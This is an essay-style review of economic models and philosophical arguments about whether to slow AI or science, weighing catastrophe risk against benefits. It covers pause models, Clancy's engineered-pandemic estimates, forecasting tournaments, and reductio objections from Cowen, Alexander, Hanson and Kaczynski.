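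### Models of pacing AI

Two papers from 2026 instead consider restraint on a single technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding its use and by waiting. Expansion is irreversible, so learning that way is risky, while waiting delays the benefits. The firm may also gain more from success than society does, or lose less from failure, which makes it too willing to expand.

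In one economic model, a regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows can get the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and changing the cap as evidence comes in. This adaptive speed limit stops a reckless firm from going too fast. If the firm goes slower than the cap, it probably has bad news about the technology or wants to wait for more information, and society benefits from that caution too. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later.

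The model leaves out the main drawback of delay in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, which is that a nuclear war or pandemic might strike during the wait. Its authors do allow for a regulator who uses the time to develop protective measures. They also think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued development taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

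Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts state risk, transition risk and safety research into one model of an AI developer:

hazard rate = (state hazard + transition hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard. If safety research produces no knowledge, slowing down only prolongs the state risk. Under that assumption, rules in Gan's scenario that shift computing power away from capability research and delay the final system by a year raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

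Delay can greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe if safety research works. One modeled scenario starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the early models aren't very dangerous. If developers use that pause for safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 percent. A pause late in the 18 months can increase the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little future risk left to prevent.

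These numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan had to choose a value that fitted those judgements. The scenario therefore can't show that a pause would work, but it does show how little the dangers outside AI might matter to the decision. Even if everything else carried a 1 percent yearly hazard, the pause would add only 0.01 to the cumulative hazard from those dangers, while removing more than 1.2 from the cumulative hazard of AI.

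Ordinary progress helps safety in one of Gan's proposals. The developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can stay on that path with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for safety. Even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Better chips give developers more computing power for safety if a regulator can hold them to a fixed pace. Without that limit, better chips would normally speed up capability research.

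## Estimates that weigh the benefits of faster progress against its risks

The economists' models show how growth could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, but their hazard rates are mostly illustrative. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, takes his risk figures from a forecasting tournament and weighs them against how much science has benefited people in the past.

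Clancy starts with a philanthropist who pays to make scientific institutions work better. This makes people richer and healthier, but the extra discoveries also bring forward the day when terrorists can engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He calls the period after that day the "time of perils", and asks whether the grant did more good than harm.

### What a year of science is worth

To find out, he compares the expected future with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause somewhat reduces people's later income and health, but it also delays the time of perils by a year.

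He introduces the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. Let d be the extra chance each year of dying in an engineered pandemic, and U the value of one lifetime. An extra year of danger threatens the child's life and also the grandchild's, since a child who dies has no children. The expected cost is 2dU. The benefits spread so slowly that only the grandchild receives them. If higher income raises the value of the grandchild's life by a proportion x, and better health raises it by y, science is worth having when:

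2dU < (x + y)U

d < (x + y)/2

Clancy assumes that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25 percent. He counts a healthy year of life as 2 units and measures the value of income by its logarithm. The extra income therefore adds about 0.0025 units a year, so x is 0.0025/2, or 0.125 percent. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years a year. He credits science with 56 percent of that rise, which makes y about 0.26 percent. The break-even value of d is therefore about 0.19 percent a year.

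The full model covers everyone alive now and in the future. In it, a discovery takes 20 years to become useful technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person worldwide, while a virus could cross the world in weeks. The danger from engineered pandemics begins around 2038, long before most of the benefits arrive. Even so, the benefits outweigh the harms as long as these pandemics add less than 0.13 to 0.15 percent to yearly mortality and don't threaten civilisation.

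Clancy also compares spending a dollar on science with giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred version of the model, science does roughly 70 times as much good. In a simpler version, it does more than 300 times as much, mostly because that version assumes that a year of health research permanently raises the rate of population growth.

### Where the risk figures come from

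The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place in 2022 and had about 170 participants. Half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were experts in subjects such as AI and biosecurity. They made forecasts alone, then debated them with their fellow superforecasters or experts, and then in mixed groups, and could revise their answers at each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accurate near-term forecasts and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

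They asked questions such as how likely an engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period, but did not ask for d. For the period to 2100, the median superforecaster said 4 percent, and the median biosecurity expert, in a group of only 14, said about 10 percent. To get yearly risks from such answers, Clancy had to make several assumptions, including that pandemics killing between 1 and 10 percent of people kill 2 percent on average.

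| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly mortality | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Added yearly extinction risk | 0.00016% (1 in 625,000) | 0.0229% (1 in 4,375) |
| Good done by a dollar of science, ignoring extinction | 68 times the benchmark | 48 times the benchmark |
| Value of the future above which faster science does net harm | about 19,000 years of present world welfare | about 95 years of present world welfare |

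The experts' mortality figure is equivalent to repeating the covid deaths of 2021, about 0.1 percent of the world's people, every two and a half years. The benefits of science still far outweigh the risks, because the mortality rate at which the two would be equal is more than three times higher.

### When the whole future is at stake

The experts' estimate of extinction risk is more than 140 times the superforecasters', and this difference can reverse the result. Clancy's break-even figures imply that a year of science is worth about eight days of the whole world's present welfare using the experts' mortality figure, and about eleven days using the superforecasters'. A 1 in 4,375 chance of losing the future outweighs a gain of eight days if the future is worth more than roughly 95 years of present welfare (4,375 times eight days). The simpler version of the model raises this threshold to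 472 years, but anyone who expects civilisation to last a few thousand years would still want to slow science down.

On the superforecasters' figures, people would have to value the future far more highly to conclude that the risks of faster science outweigh its benefits, and some people do. By Clancy's formula, a year in which people are ten times as rich as today is worth about 2.2 present years. Ten thousand such years would be enough for the risks to outweigh the benefits, unless we discount the distant future because we know so little about it.

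Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One reason is that participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to see less danger. The top fifth of experts on this measure put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1.1 percent, while the bottom fifth put it at 32 percent. He also suspects that pessimists are drawn to the study of catastrophe. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14 percent chance that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events would kill a tenth of humanity, while the least worried third gave 0.01 percent, though AI has no obvious connection to these events. He also cites an older exercise in which specialists predicted biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one took place.

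Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50 percent chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, in which case slowing science would come too late. If they haven't, he sees a 50 percent chance that faster science would reduce the risk by getting the world through the time of perils sooner. Health research can respond quickly to a crisis. For example, about 5 percent of new academic papers after May 2020 related to covid. Multiplying his three probabilities (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5) gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

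That is low, but it doesn't settle the matter. A 6 percent chance of facing the yearly risk the experts estimate amounts to a risk of about 1 in 70,000 a year. On his weights, a year of science is worth about ten days of present welfare, so the risk outweighs the gain if the future is worth more than about 1,900 years of present welfare. This calculation leaves out the cases in which faster science makes people safer, and including them might well reverse the result. Clancy chooses not to do this kind of calculation because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience.

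### Why Clancy leaves out AI

These figures include only the risk from engineered pandemics. Clancy excludes the danger from AI partly because large laboratories outside academia now drive AI progress, whereas most fundamental advances in the life sciences still come from universities.

If he is right, the claim that all science adds to AI risk is much weaker for today's research than for the research of past decades. A larger grant to a university biologist, for example, doesn't give OpenAI more chips. And if discoveries take about 20 years to affect technology, as Clancy estimates, most basic research done in 2026 will come too late to help build advanced AI that arrives before the mid-2040s. But 20 years is only a rule of thumb, and academic work on AI itself can spread much faster. Clancy gives his reason in a footnote and doesn't measure how much the laboratories still learn from universities.

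AI could also add to the biological danger. Clancy cites research suggesting that the main obstacle to making bioweapons has been laboratory skill rather than materials, and he expects language models to supply some of that skill. If the necessary discoveries are already published and AI will soon help people use them, pausing science would not protect anyone. This danger would be a reason to restrict what AI systems explain, but not to slow research on malaria.

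Clancy does include AI in the model in another way, by assuming a 1.6 percent chance each year that it transforms society, after which past trends would no longer show what science is worth. Smaller chances of other upheavals bring the total to 2 percent a year. A benefit 74 years away then has a 22 percent chance of arriving before any such upheaval, while a danger 15 years away has a 74 percent chance. If the total were 5 percent a year, those chances would fall to 2 and 46 percent. People who expect advanced AI soon should therefore give less weight to the long-run benefits of science than Clancy does, unless they think AI will also deliver those benefits much sooner.

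### What it costs to delay AI

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (August 2022) compares the danger of building superintelligent AI with the danger of waiting. McAleese guesses that building it in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would remove about 1 percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve.

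While the world waits, it remains exposed to state risk, which builds up over time. McAleese takes his figures from Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per century for each of nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and much lower for natural disasters. These risks total about 0.003 percent a year. Waiting a year would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

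The comparison is closer once it includes other dangerous inventions. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, add up to about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI. McAleese concludes that hurrying AI might be safer if these dangers are larger than that or growing. On McAleese's own figures, though, waiting still looks better. Spread evenly, 8 percent a century is 0.08 percentage points a year, so a year's delay would reduce the total risk if safety research achieved more than about a twelfth of what he guessed.

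McAleese's inputs are out of date. Of the four forecasts he listed, three gave even odds of human-level or transformative AI by 2040 or 2041, and the fourth gave even odds by 2066. His example of a recent system was GPT-3. In the October 2026 survey, nearly half of the AI researchers thought that human-level AI was already here or at most two years away. At 1 point a year, the risk would fall from 50 percent to 31 percent by 2041, but only to 44 percent by 2028. The rate of 1 point a year may be out of date too. McAleese expected safety work to become more useful as models came to resemble the first superintelligent ones, so a year of it may now reduce the risk by more than 1 point. It may also reduce the risk by less, since the rate was a guess.

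### How the tournament's forecasts have fared

Participants in the tournament also disagreed about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3 percent. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that four months of argument did little to reduce the disagreement, and they suggest that participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed what they already thought.

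By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

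The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how much long-term risk they saw.

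This makes Clancy's 3 to 1 preference for the superforecasters harder to defend. They were least accurate about AI, and Clancy expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build. But predicting a mathematics score is very different from predicting a pandemic, so the results are only a modest reason to move towards the experts' view.

A hundred years of survival would hardly help anyone tell which group is right about extinction, because both estimates make survival likely. Humanity's chance of surviving a century is about 98 percent if the yearly risk is 1 in 4,375, and 99.98 percent if it is 1 in 625,000.

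### When the answer depends on a tiny probability

The tournament's organisers knew about this problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about what to do after the tournament, adds that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but exaggerate it when asked to think about it.

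Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. When the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. Wording probably affects practised forecasters less, but Clancy's result depends on a disagreement of only a factor of 143.

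Estimates like his are more useful for finding out what an argument depends on. In both versions of his model, neither group's forecast of ordinary pandemic deaths comes near the level at which science would do more harm than good. Someone who opposes faster science because of engineered pandemics therefore has to rely on the risk of extinction or a collapse of civilisation, and on how much the future is worth.

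AI makes the calculation even more sensitive. Suppose the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare and each year of delay lowers the risk from AI by 1 percentage point, as McAleese guessed. Leaving pandemics aside, a year of the world's science would then do net harm if it brought advanced AI forward by three hours. Nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure of its direction. If the same year of science also helped safety researchers enough to lower the risk from AI by 4 in a million, it would do net good.

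## The objection that the argument proves too much

On some assumptions, a year of the world's science does net harm if it brings advanced AI forward by three hours. Many people would take that result as a sign that the reasoning is wrong. This objection is a reductio, an argument that refutes a claim by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Critics use two kinds of reductio here, and a good answer to one may not answer the other.

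The contribution form is about what helps to build AI:

1. If something adds to the risk from AI, people should oppose it.
2. Schools, power plants and medicine add to the risk from AI.
3. So people should oppose schools, power plants and medicine.
4. That is absurd, so at least one of the premises is false.

The analogy form is about the reasons people give for fearing AI:

1. People want to stop AI because it is powerful, nobody can foresee its effects, and it could do terrible damage.
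2. Those reasons applied just as well to fire, printing and electricity.
3. So if they justify stopping AI, they would have justified stopping fire, printing and electricity.
4. That is absurd, so they don't justify stopping AI.

Someone who wants to restrain only AI can accept the contribution form of the objection, because it counts only against broad opposition to technology. The analogy form also challenges selective restraint.

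### Fire, printing and the limits of prediction

The economist Tyler Cowen argues by analogy in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He observes that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing, and would also choose to have fire, even though it can kill people and burn down cities.

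Cowen concludes that "radical agnosticism" is the right response to predictions of catastrophe, because every specific future is unlikely, including the one where AI kills everyone. He also suspects that debate makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a world in which everything holds together. He supports work on AI safety and has funded some of it. One objection is that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Cowen replies that the long calm Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, so they can't choose to stay on the ground.

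The Free Press reprinted the essay with an introduction that sums up Cowen's argument as the claim that AI, like the car and the internet, cannot and will not be stopped. That is a different argument, since a technology could be both unstoppable and disastrous.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The title's fallacy is reasoning that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as trade, converts or uranium, with killing everyone as only one of them. That wouldn't make the chance of death 1 percent, because the items need not be equally likely and anyone could halve the figure by thinking of another hundred.

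Alexander is less convincing about what to do instead. He proposes giving a 50 percent chance to any statement we know nothing about, but three mutually exclusive outcomes can't each have a 50 percent chance. His own 33 percent estimate for extinction comes from thinking about AI in particular. Cowen has a similar problem, because he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is a long-range forecast of the kind he thinks nobody can make.

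Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts nearly all of Cowen's account of history. He thinks almost every invention of the past 10,000 years was good, and that most suppressed technologies would have been good too. He would even apply Cowen's reasoning to the AI of 2023. But he expects AI far beyond human ability to take control of the future, and he thinks most of the ways that could happen would leave little that people value, so uncertainty about the details doesn't reassure him. If such AI must be built eventually, he would rather work on making it safe first.

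He also doubts that fire's effects were so unpredictable. In the version of the Prometheus myth he learned, the gods kept fire from humans because it would let them grow strong enough to displace the gods. Someone might have predicted that humans would use fire to dominate the Earth at other animals' expense, even though nobody could have foreseen steam engines. Such predictions are easier to make in hindsight. But a broad prediction can be right even when nobody can predict the details, and the fear of AI is partly a broad prediction.

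Alexander considers whether Cowen might be relying on a base rate: perhaps people have made a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everyone. Alexander answers that new human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which suggests that when something more intelligent arrives, it replaces what came before nearly 100 percent of the time. Choosing between these base rates requires an argument about whether AI is more like a past invention or a new human species.

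Even the inventions alone support less confidence than they seem to. If each carried a chance p of killing everyone, the chance that all hundred turned out safe is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If p is 3 percent, the chance of a record with no failures is about 5 percent, so the record makes a risk that high look unlikely. If p is 1 percent, the chance is 37 percent, so such a record would not be surprising. A person who treats AI as one more invention therefore has good reason to reject Alexander's 33 percent, but not to dismiss a risk of 1 percent, which amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. The record is also somewhat biased, because nobody would survive to record a failure.

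Cowen has more recently challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that they have mostly given him optimistic advice, such as to buy shares in Nvidia, and that it paid off well. Investments are a poor test of this fear, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, and someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful before it goes wrong should own AI companies.

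### Lists of past panics

In his 2023 essay on AI, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, argues from people's past fears of new technology. He writes that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic. He reads the Prometheus myth as an early case, in which fear of fire hid benefits that far outweighed its dangers.

Andreessen grants that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about, and that many useful technologies have also done harm. He therefore needs another reason to think AI won't cause human extinction. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more acquire a wish to kill than a toaster will. The history of panics adds little to his case, whether or not he is right about AI.

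*AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* describes Andreessen and LeCun as both arguing that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, and so are probably overestimating the risks of AI. In a public debate, LeCun cited Socrates' objections to writing, the Catholic Church's objections to printing, and an old belief that train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The post objects that these examples all come from technologies that turned out well. They omit airships, which were too dangerous for mass transport, as anyone who warned about them correctly said.

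A commenter defended the examples on different grounds, arguing that fire and engines were not safe at first. Engines often caught fire until engineers, after many failures, learned to add firewalls and suppression systems, and in the worst case a city burned down. On this view, the history is good news about AI if people survive their early mistakes with it and can learn from them. The post's author replied that critics doubt exactly this condition.

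In a later Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander responds to someone who argued that AI will be safe because people once worried needlessly about coffee. He points out that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. A few false alarms don't show that AI is safe unless false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anybody has established this. He adds that the fears about coffee were right, since kings thought coffee houses would breed revolution and people did use them to organise revolutions in England and France.

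A reader of Astral Codex Ten saw more merit in this kind of argument. If people can't tell Plato's complaints about the young from modern ones, then the young probably haven't been getting steadily worse. When people make the same complaint in every age, it is weak evidence that anything has changed.

The objection is fair when the complaints really are the same. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine scares and finds that the dread sounds identical each time. But the fears it describes differ a good deal. Critics feared that writing would weaken memory, bicycles would disfigure riders' faces, the telegraph would destroy leisure, and cameras would end privacy. None of these fears was about human extinction, so the list is better evidence against worries about AI's effects on culture or jobs than against the worry that AI will cause extinction.

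People were still making the argument by analogy in late 2026. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, offers history as a helpful guide to times that can feel unprecedented. In Townhall's *Free AI* (2026), Alex Epstein compares opponents of AI to opponents of fossil fuels, who in his view deny huge benefits and exaggerate hazards that people know how to solve. Alexander puts global warming on his list of dangers that people took too lightly. Epstein and Alexander would therefore draw opposite lessons from fossil fuels, and readers have to know what they themselves think about climate change before the comparison can help them think about AI.

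### Hanson on fear of the future

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who fear AI are really afraid of the future in general. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he observes that cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, roughly as fast as their economies and technology. He expects that rate to rise more than fifty-fold within about a century. Our descendants would then soon have values very different from ours, and they might arrive in our lifetimes and be far more powerful than we are. He concludes that people who want to stop AI because its values may not match ours should want to stop all change, even without AI.

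He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance, and that progress continued partly because people didn't understand what was coming.

Most of those who replied to Hanson said they worried far more about AI than about strange descendants, because human descendants would still share much of what we value. Hanson complained that they couldn't explain why. One reader objected that he and his friends welcome new technology in general, but fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Another thought Hanson had left out the obvious difference that all humans die in the AI future.

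In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson replies that working adults could kill the retired and take their property, and argues that the threat of punishment does more than shared values to prevent this. He expects law and competition to restrain AI systems in the same way. They can do so only if people, or AI systems on their side, remain able to enforce the law against the most capable systems.

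His comparison also depends on the fifty-fold acceleration. It is hard to see what could cause that except AI or something close to it, such as the computer emulations of human brains Hanson has written a book about. If so, stopping AI would also prevent much of the rapid cultural change, so a person could consistently oppose AI while accepting change at its ordinary speed.

Hanson writes in Quillette that a proposal to stop changing, or to allow only widely approved changes, may be worth considering, so he doesn't treat the broad conclusion as absurd. But he says AI isn't the fundamental problem.

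*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. It argues that if AI comes to produce nearly all economic growth, stopping AI would be much like stopping technology itself. One reader replied that even if AI became no more intelligent after 2027, the economy would grow by more than 5 percent a year as companies put existing systems into robots. The author doubted this, because limits on GPU supply would slow robotics too. But the comparison assumes that electricity and AI carry similar dangers. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could accept much slower growth to reduce that risk noticeably.

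In an unusually candid version of the historical argument, the same essay grants that farming destroyed whole hunter-gatherer cultures through war, slavery and replacement, and that hunter-gatherers would have been right to see it as the end of their world. Its author would accept that trade again, and counts future AI minds as part of the world that continues. A reader who doesn't share that view of AI minds may well find the example alarming.

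### One scanner and three exceptions

People tend to raise the contribution form in passing. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, who denied that machine learning leads to general intelligence, compared fear of it to a demand that people stop stacking rocks in case the pile turns into the Burj Dubai. Progress in AI has made the reader's position harder to believe, and ordinary technologies did help to produce today's systems. The second premise is therefore true, although most of the contributions are tiny. The first premise needs an exception, and people might reasonably propose several.

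Suppose a hospital buys a scanner containing $20,000 worth of NVIDIA chips, which turn raw signals into images and could also train AI models. The price is an invented figure. It is about one ten-millionth of NVIDIA's $215.9 billion revenue in the year to January 2026. Assume, very generously, that the sale raises AI developers' effective compute by the same proportion. With the logarithm of effective compute growing by 2.75 a year, advanced AI would arrive about one second sooner:

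20,000 / 215.9 billion = 9.3 × 10⁻⁸

9.3 × 10⁻⁸ / 2.75 = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ years ≈ 1.1 seconds

If each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, as McAleese guessed, losing that second of delay raises it by about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 8.2 billion people alive, this means about three expected deaths. A scanner that examines 50,000 patients over its lifetime would have to save one in every 17,000 of them to offset those deaths, and a machine that finds tumours and strokes should easily do that.

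People already accept far worse trade-offs. *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (Wittasek, 2026) retells a thought experiment by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who asked his students whether they would accept a gift that made life more pleasant but killed a thousand young people a year. Nearly all refused. He then asked how the gift differed from the car, which was killing about 55,000 Americans a year.

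Weighing the benefits against the risk depends on weights that someone has to choose. If the future is worth 10,000 years of the world's present welfare, the same second is equivalent to losing about 28,000 years of life. At 20 extra years per patient, the scanner would have to save 1,400 people, or one in every 36 it examines, to make up for that loss. It might well save fewer, and then the absurd conclusion would follow again. A person could avoid that conclusion by discounting the distant future, or by counting what healthier people contribute to safety.

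**Ignoring tiny or replaceable contributions.** A simpler rule is to disregard any contribution that is too small to notice or would have happened anyway. This rule clearly excuses the hospital's scanner purchase. A one-second effect is undetectable, and because NVIDIA's chips are in short supply, an AI company would probably have bought them if the hospital hadn't. The purchase may even have delayed AI slightly.

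But tiny contributions can add up. No single gamer made a noticeable difference to AI by buying a graphics card, yet gamers and designers together once provided most of NVIDIA's revenue. Under this rule, each of them could ignore an effect that was large in total. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that worsens the pain of a thousand victims by too little to notice. Together, they leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other people's acts.

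The reductio still fails if we judge a whole group of purchases together. A hundred thousand scanners might bring AI forward by about 30 hours, but they would also help a hundred thousand times as many patients as one would. If one scanner is worth having, so are all of them, unless the harm grows faster than the number of scanners.

Replaceability, the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, is the more dangerous one because AI developers can use it too. Adam Thierer warns in Townhall that if Americans get AI policy wrong, "the Chinese are there waiting". If a contribution doesn't count when a rival would have made it, then no company in a close race contributes to the risk, however reckless it is. Anyone who wants to restrain AI has to reject this reasoning, or at least add that an agreement could bind the rivals too.

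Every injury has endless causes, so courts have to decide how far back to trace it. In most negligence cases, it isn't enough to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's act. The act must also be a proximate cause, which roughly means that the harm was foreseeable and that nothing too unexpected came in between. Someone else's deliberate wrongdoing often frees the defendant from liability. For example, a shop that sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer isn't liable if the customer stabs someone with it.

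The hospital's scanner can lead to a catastrophe only if executives decide to train a dangerous model. They know far more about the danger than the hospital does, and they could stop. On this principle, people should oppose the training and not the scanner, which is the conclusion most people want, and reaching it requires no arithmetic about seconds.

It is less clear why distance should matter so much. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a New York case of 1928, railway guards helped a man onto a moving train. He dropped a parcel of fireworks, and the explosion knocked over some scales, which injured Helen Palsgraf further along the platform. The court ruled against her, four to three. Judge William Andrews dissented, but he admitted that with proximate cause "the law arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point", for reasons of convenience, public policy and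 a rough sense of justice.

Those are good reasons when a court is deciding who should pay for an injury. A government trying to prevent one may have to act earlier in the chain of causes. It can restrict the sale of fertiliser that people use in explosives, even though the bomber would be the nearest deliberate cause, because sellers are easier to find than bombers. Controls on chip exports follow the same reasoning. The principle also fits less well if nobody intends the catastrophe. Developers who lost control of a model would be guilty of recklessness at most, so the principle has to cover people who knowingly take a risk. A company that designs chips especially for those developers would then be harder to excuse than the hospital.

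### Kaczynski and the inseparability of technology

A reductio doesn't work against someone who accepts the supposedly absurd conclusion, as the mail bomber Theodore Kaczynski did. He argues in his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), that people can't keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad ones. His example is modern medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on equipment so expensive that only a rich, technologically advanced society can supply it.

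He also argued that judging technologies one at a time misleads people. The car seemed to give its first owners more freedom and take nothing from anybody else. Then cities spread out until most people had to drive. Each advance looks desirable by itself, but together they leave people with less control over their lives. He expected society to become so dependent on intelligent machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. He concluded that reform was hopeless and that the whole industrial system had to be eliminated.

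Kaczynski is right that technologies depend on one another, but not every technology depends on every other. A scanner needs advanced chips, but it doesn't need anyone to train a model that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Governments took the lead out of petrol and people kept driving, so a harmful practice can sometimes be separated from a technology even after the practice has spread everywhere. He could correctly answer that removing lead left people just as dependent on cars. That shows some harms are harder to separate from a technology than others, but it doesn't show that all harms are inseparable.

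Kaczynski's remedy is much harder to defend. He accepted that a sudden collapse would kill many people, because the world could no longer feed itself without advanced technology. Someone who opposes AI to prevent mass death, rather than to protect freedom, can't easily accept those deaths. The collapse also might not be permanent. Survivors could rebuild industry and go through the same dangers again, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of a world set back to 1924. Kaczynski thought it was no use worrying about that, since nobody can predict or control what happens 500 or 1,000 years from now.

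## Whether AI differs from other technologies

Most people who want to restrain AI don't share Kaczynski's hostility to technology. They approve of vaccines, railways and cheaper solar panels, but regard advanced AI as an exception. That position makes sense only if AI differs from those technologies in some way that makes it more dangerous.

### The average record of technology

In Slow Boring, Yglesias agrees that technology has made people's lives far better, but he rejects the common argument that AI will therefore probably do the same. He blames the activists of the 1970s for burdening nuclear power with so many rules that it became uneconomic, but he is also glad that nobody can buy a nuclear weapon at Walmart. Both technologies split atoms, and being for or against technology in general doesn't help anyone distinguish between them.

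The word "technology" covers ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, which have very little in common. People who list technology's successes also tend to leave out nerve gas and hydrogen bombs because they think of those as weapons rather than technology, which makes technology's record look better than it is.

People who trust technology's past record reply that it is still evidence about AI. "Lying is wrong" is a good rule even though it has exceptions, and "technological progress is good" may be too, as long as strong evidence can override it. They add that many people distrust new technology but happily use what was new ten years ago, so the public is probably too gloomy about AI as well. That is a fair reason to discount a vague dread of AI, but a weaker answer to someone who describes a specific way AI could go wrong.

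Technology's good overall record can be misleading about a particular kind of technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that 990 of the last 1,000 technologies each did 1 unit of good and the other ten each did 20 units of harm. The average is +0.79, so a person who knows nothing else about a new technology should welcome it. Now suppose that 40 of the 1,000 could spread beyond their makers' control, including eight of the ten harmful ones. Those 40 did 32 units of good and 160 of harm, an average of −3.2 each. Anyone who knows that a new technology could also spread beyond its makers' control should therefore disregard the overall average.

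Choosing the smaller group is difficult, as it was when Alexander compared AI with new human species rather than with past inventions. Some defenders of the broad comparison think nobody can choose one until advanced AI exists, and that the largest set of examples gives the best estimate until then. But extra examples help only if they are relevant. An insurer with records of a million commuters and forty racing drivers should not use the commuters' records to price a racing driver's policy.

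A person can also trust technology's good track record and still want to stop developing AI. If AI has a 90 percent chance of bringing enormous benefits and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, it will most likely be one of the best technologies ever, but many people would still think the risk is far too high.

One of Yglesias's readers thought he had misunderstood the optimists. According to this reader, they accept that not all progress is good, but they don't trust activists and officials to decide which kinds to allow. The history of nuclear power gives some support to this distrust, which is a serious objection to selective restraint even if AI is an exception.

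### Four proposed differences

People who treat AI as an exception mostly point to four features. Cars, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are useful test cases, because societies welcomed cars and have tried hard to restrict the other two.

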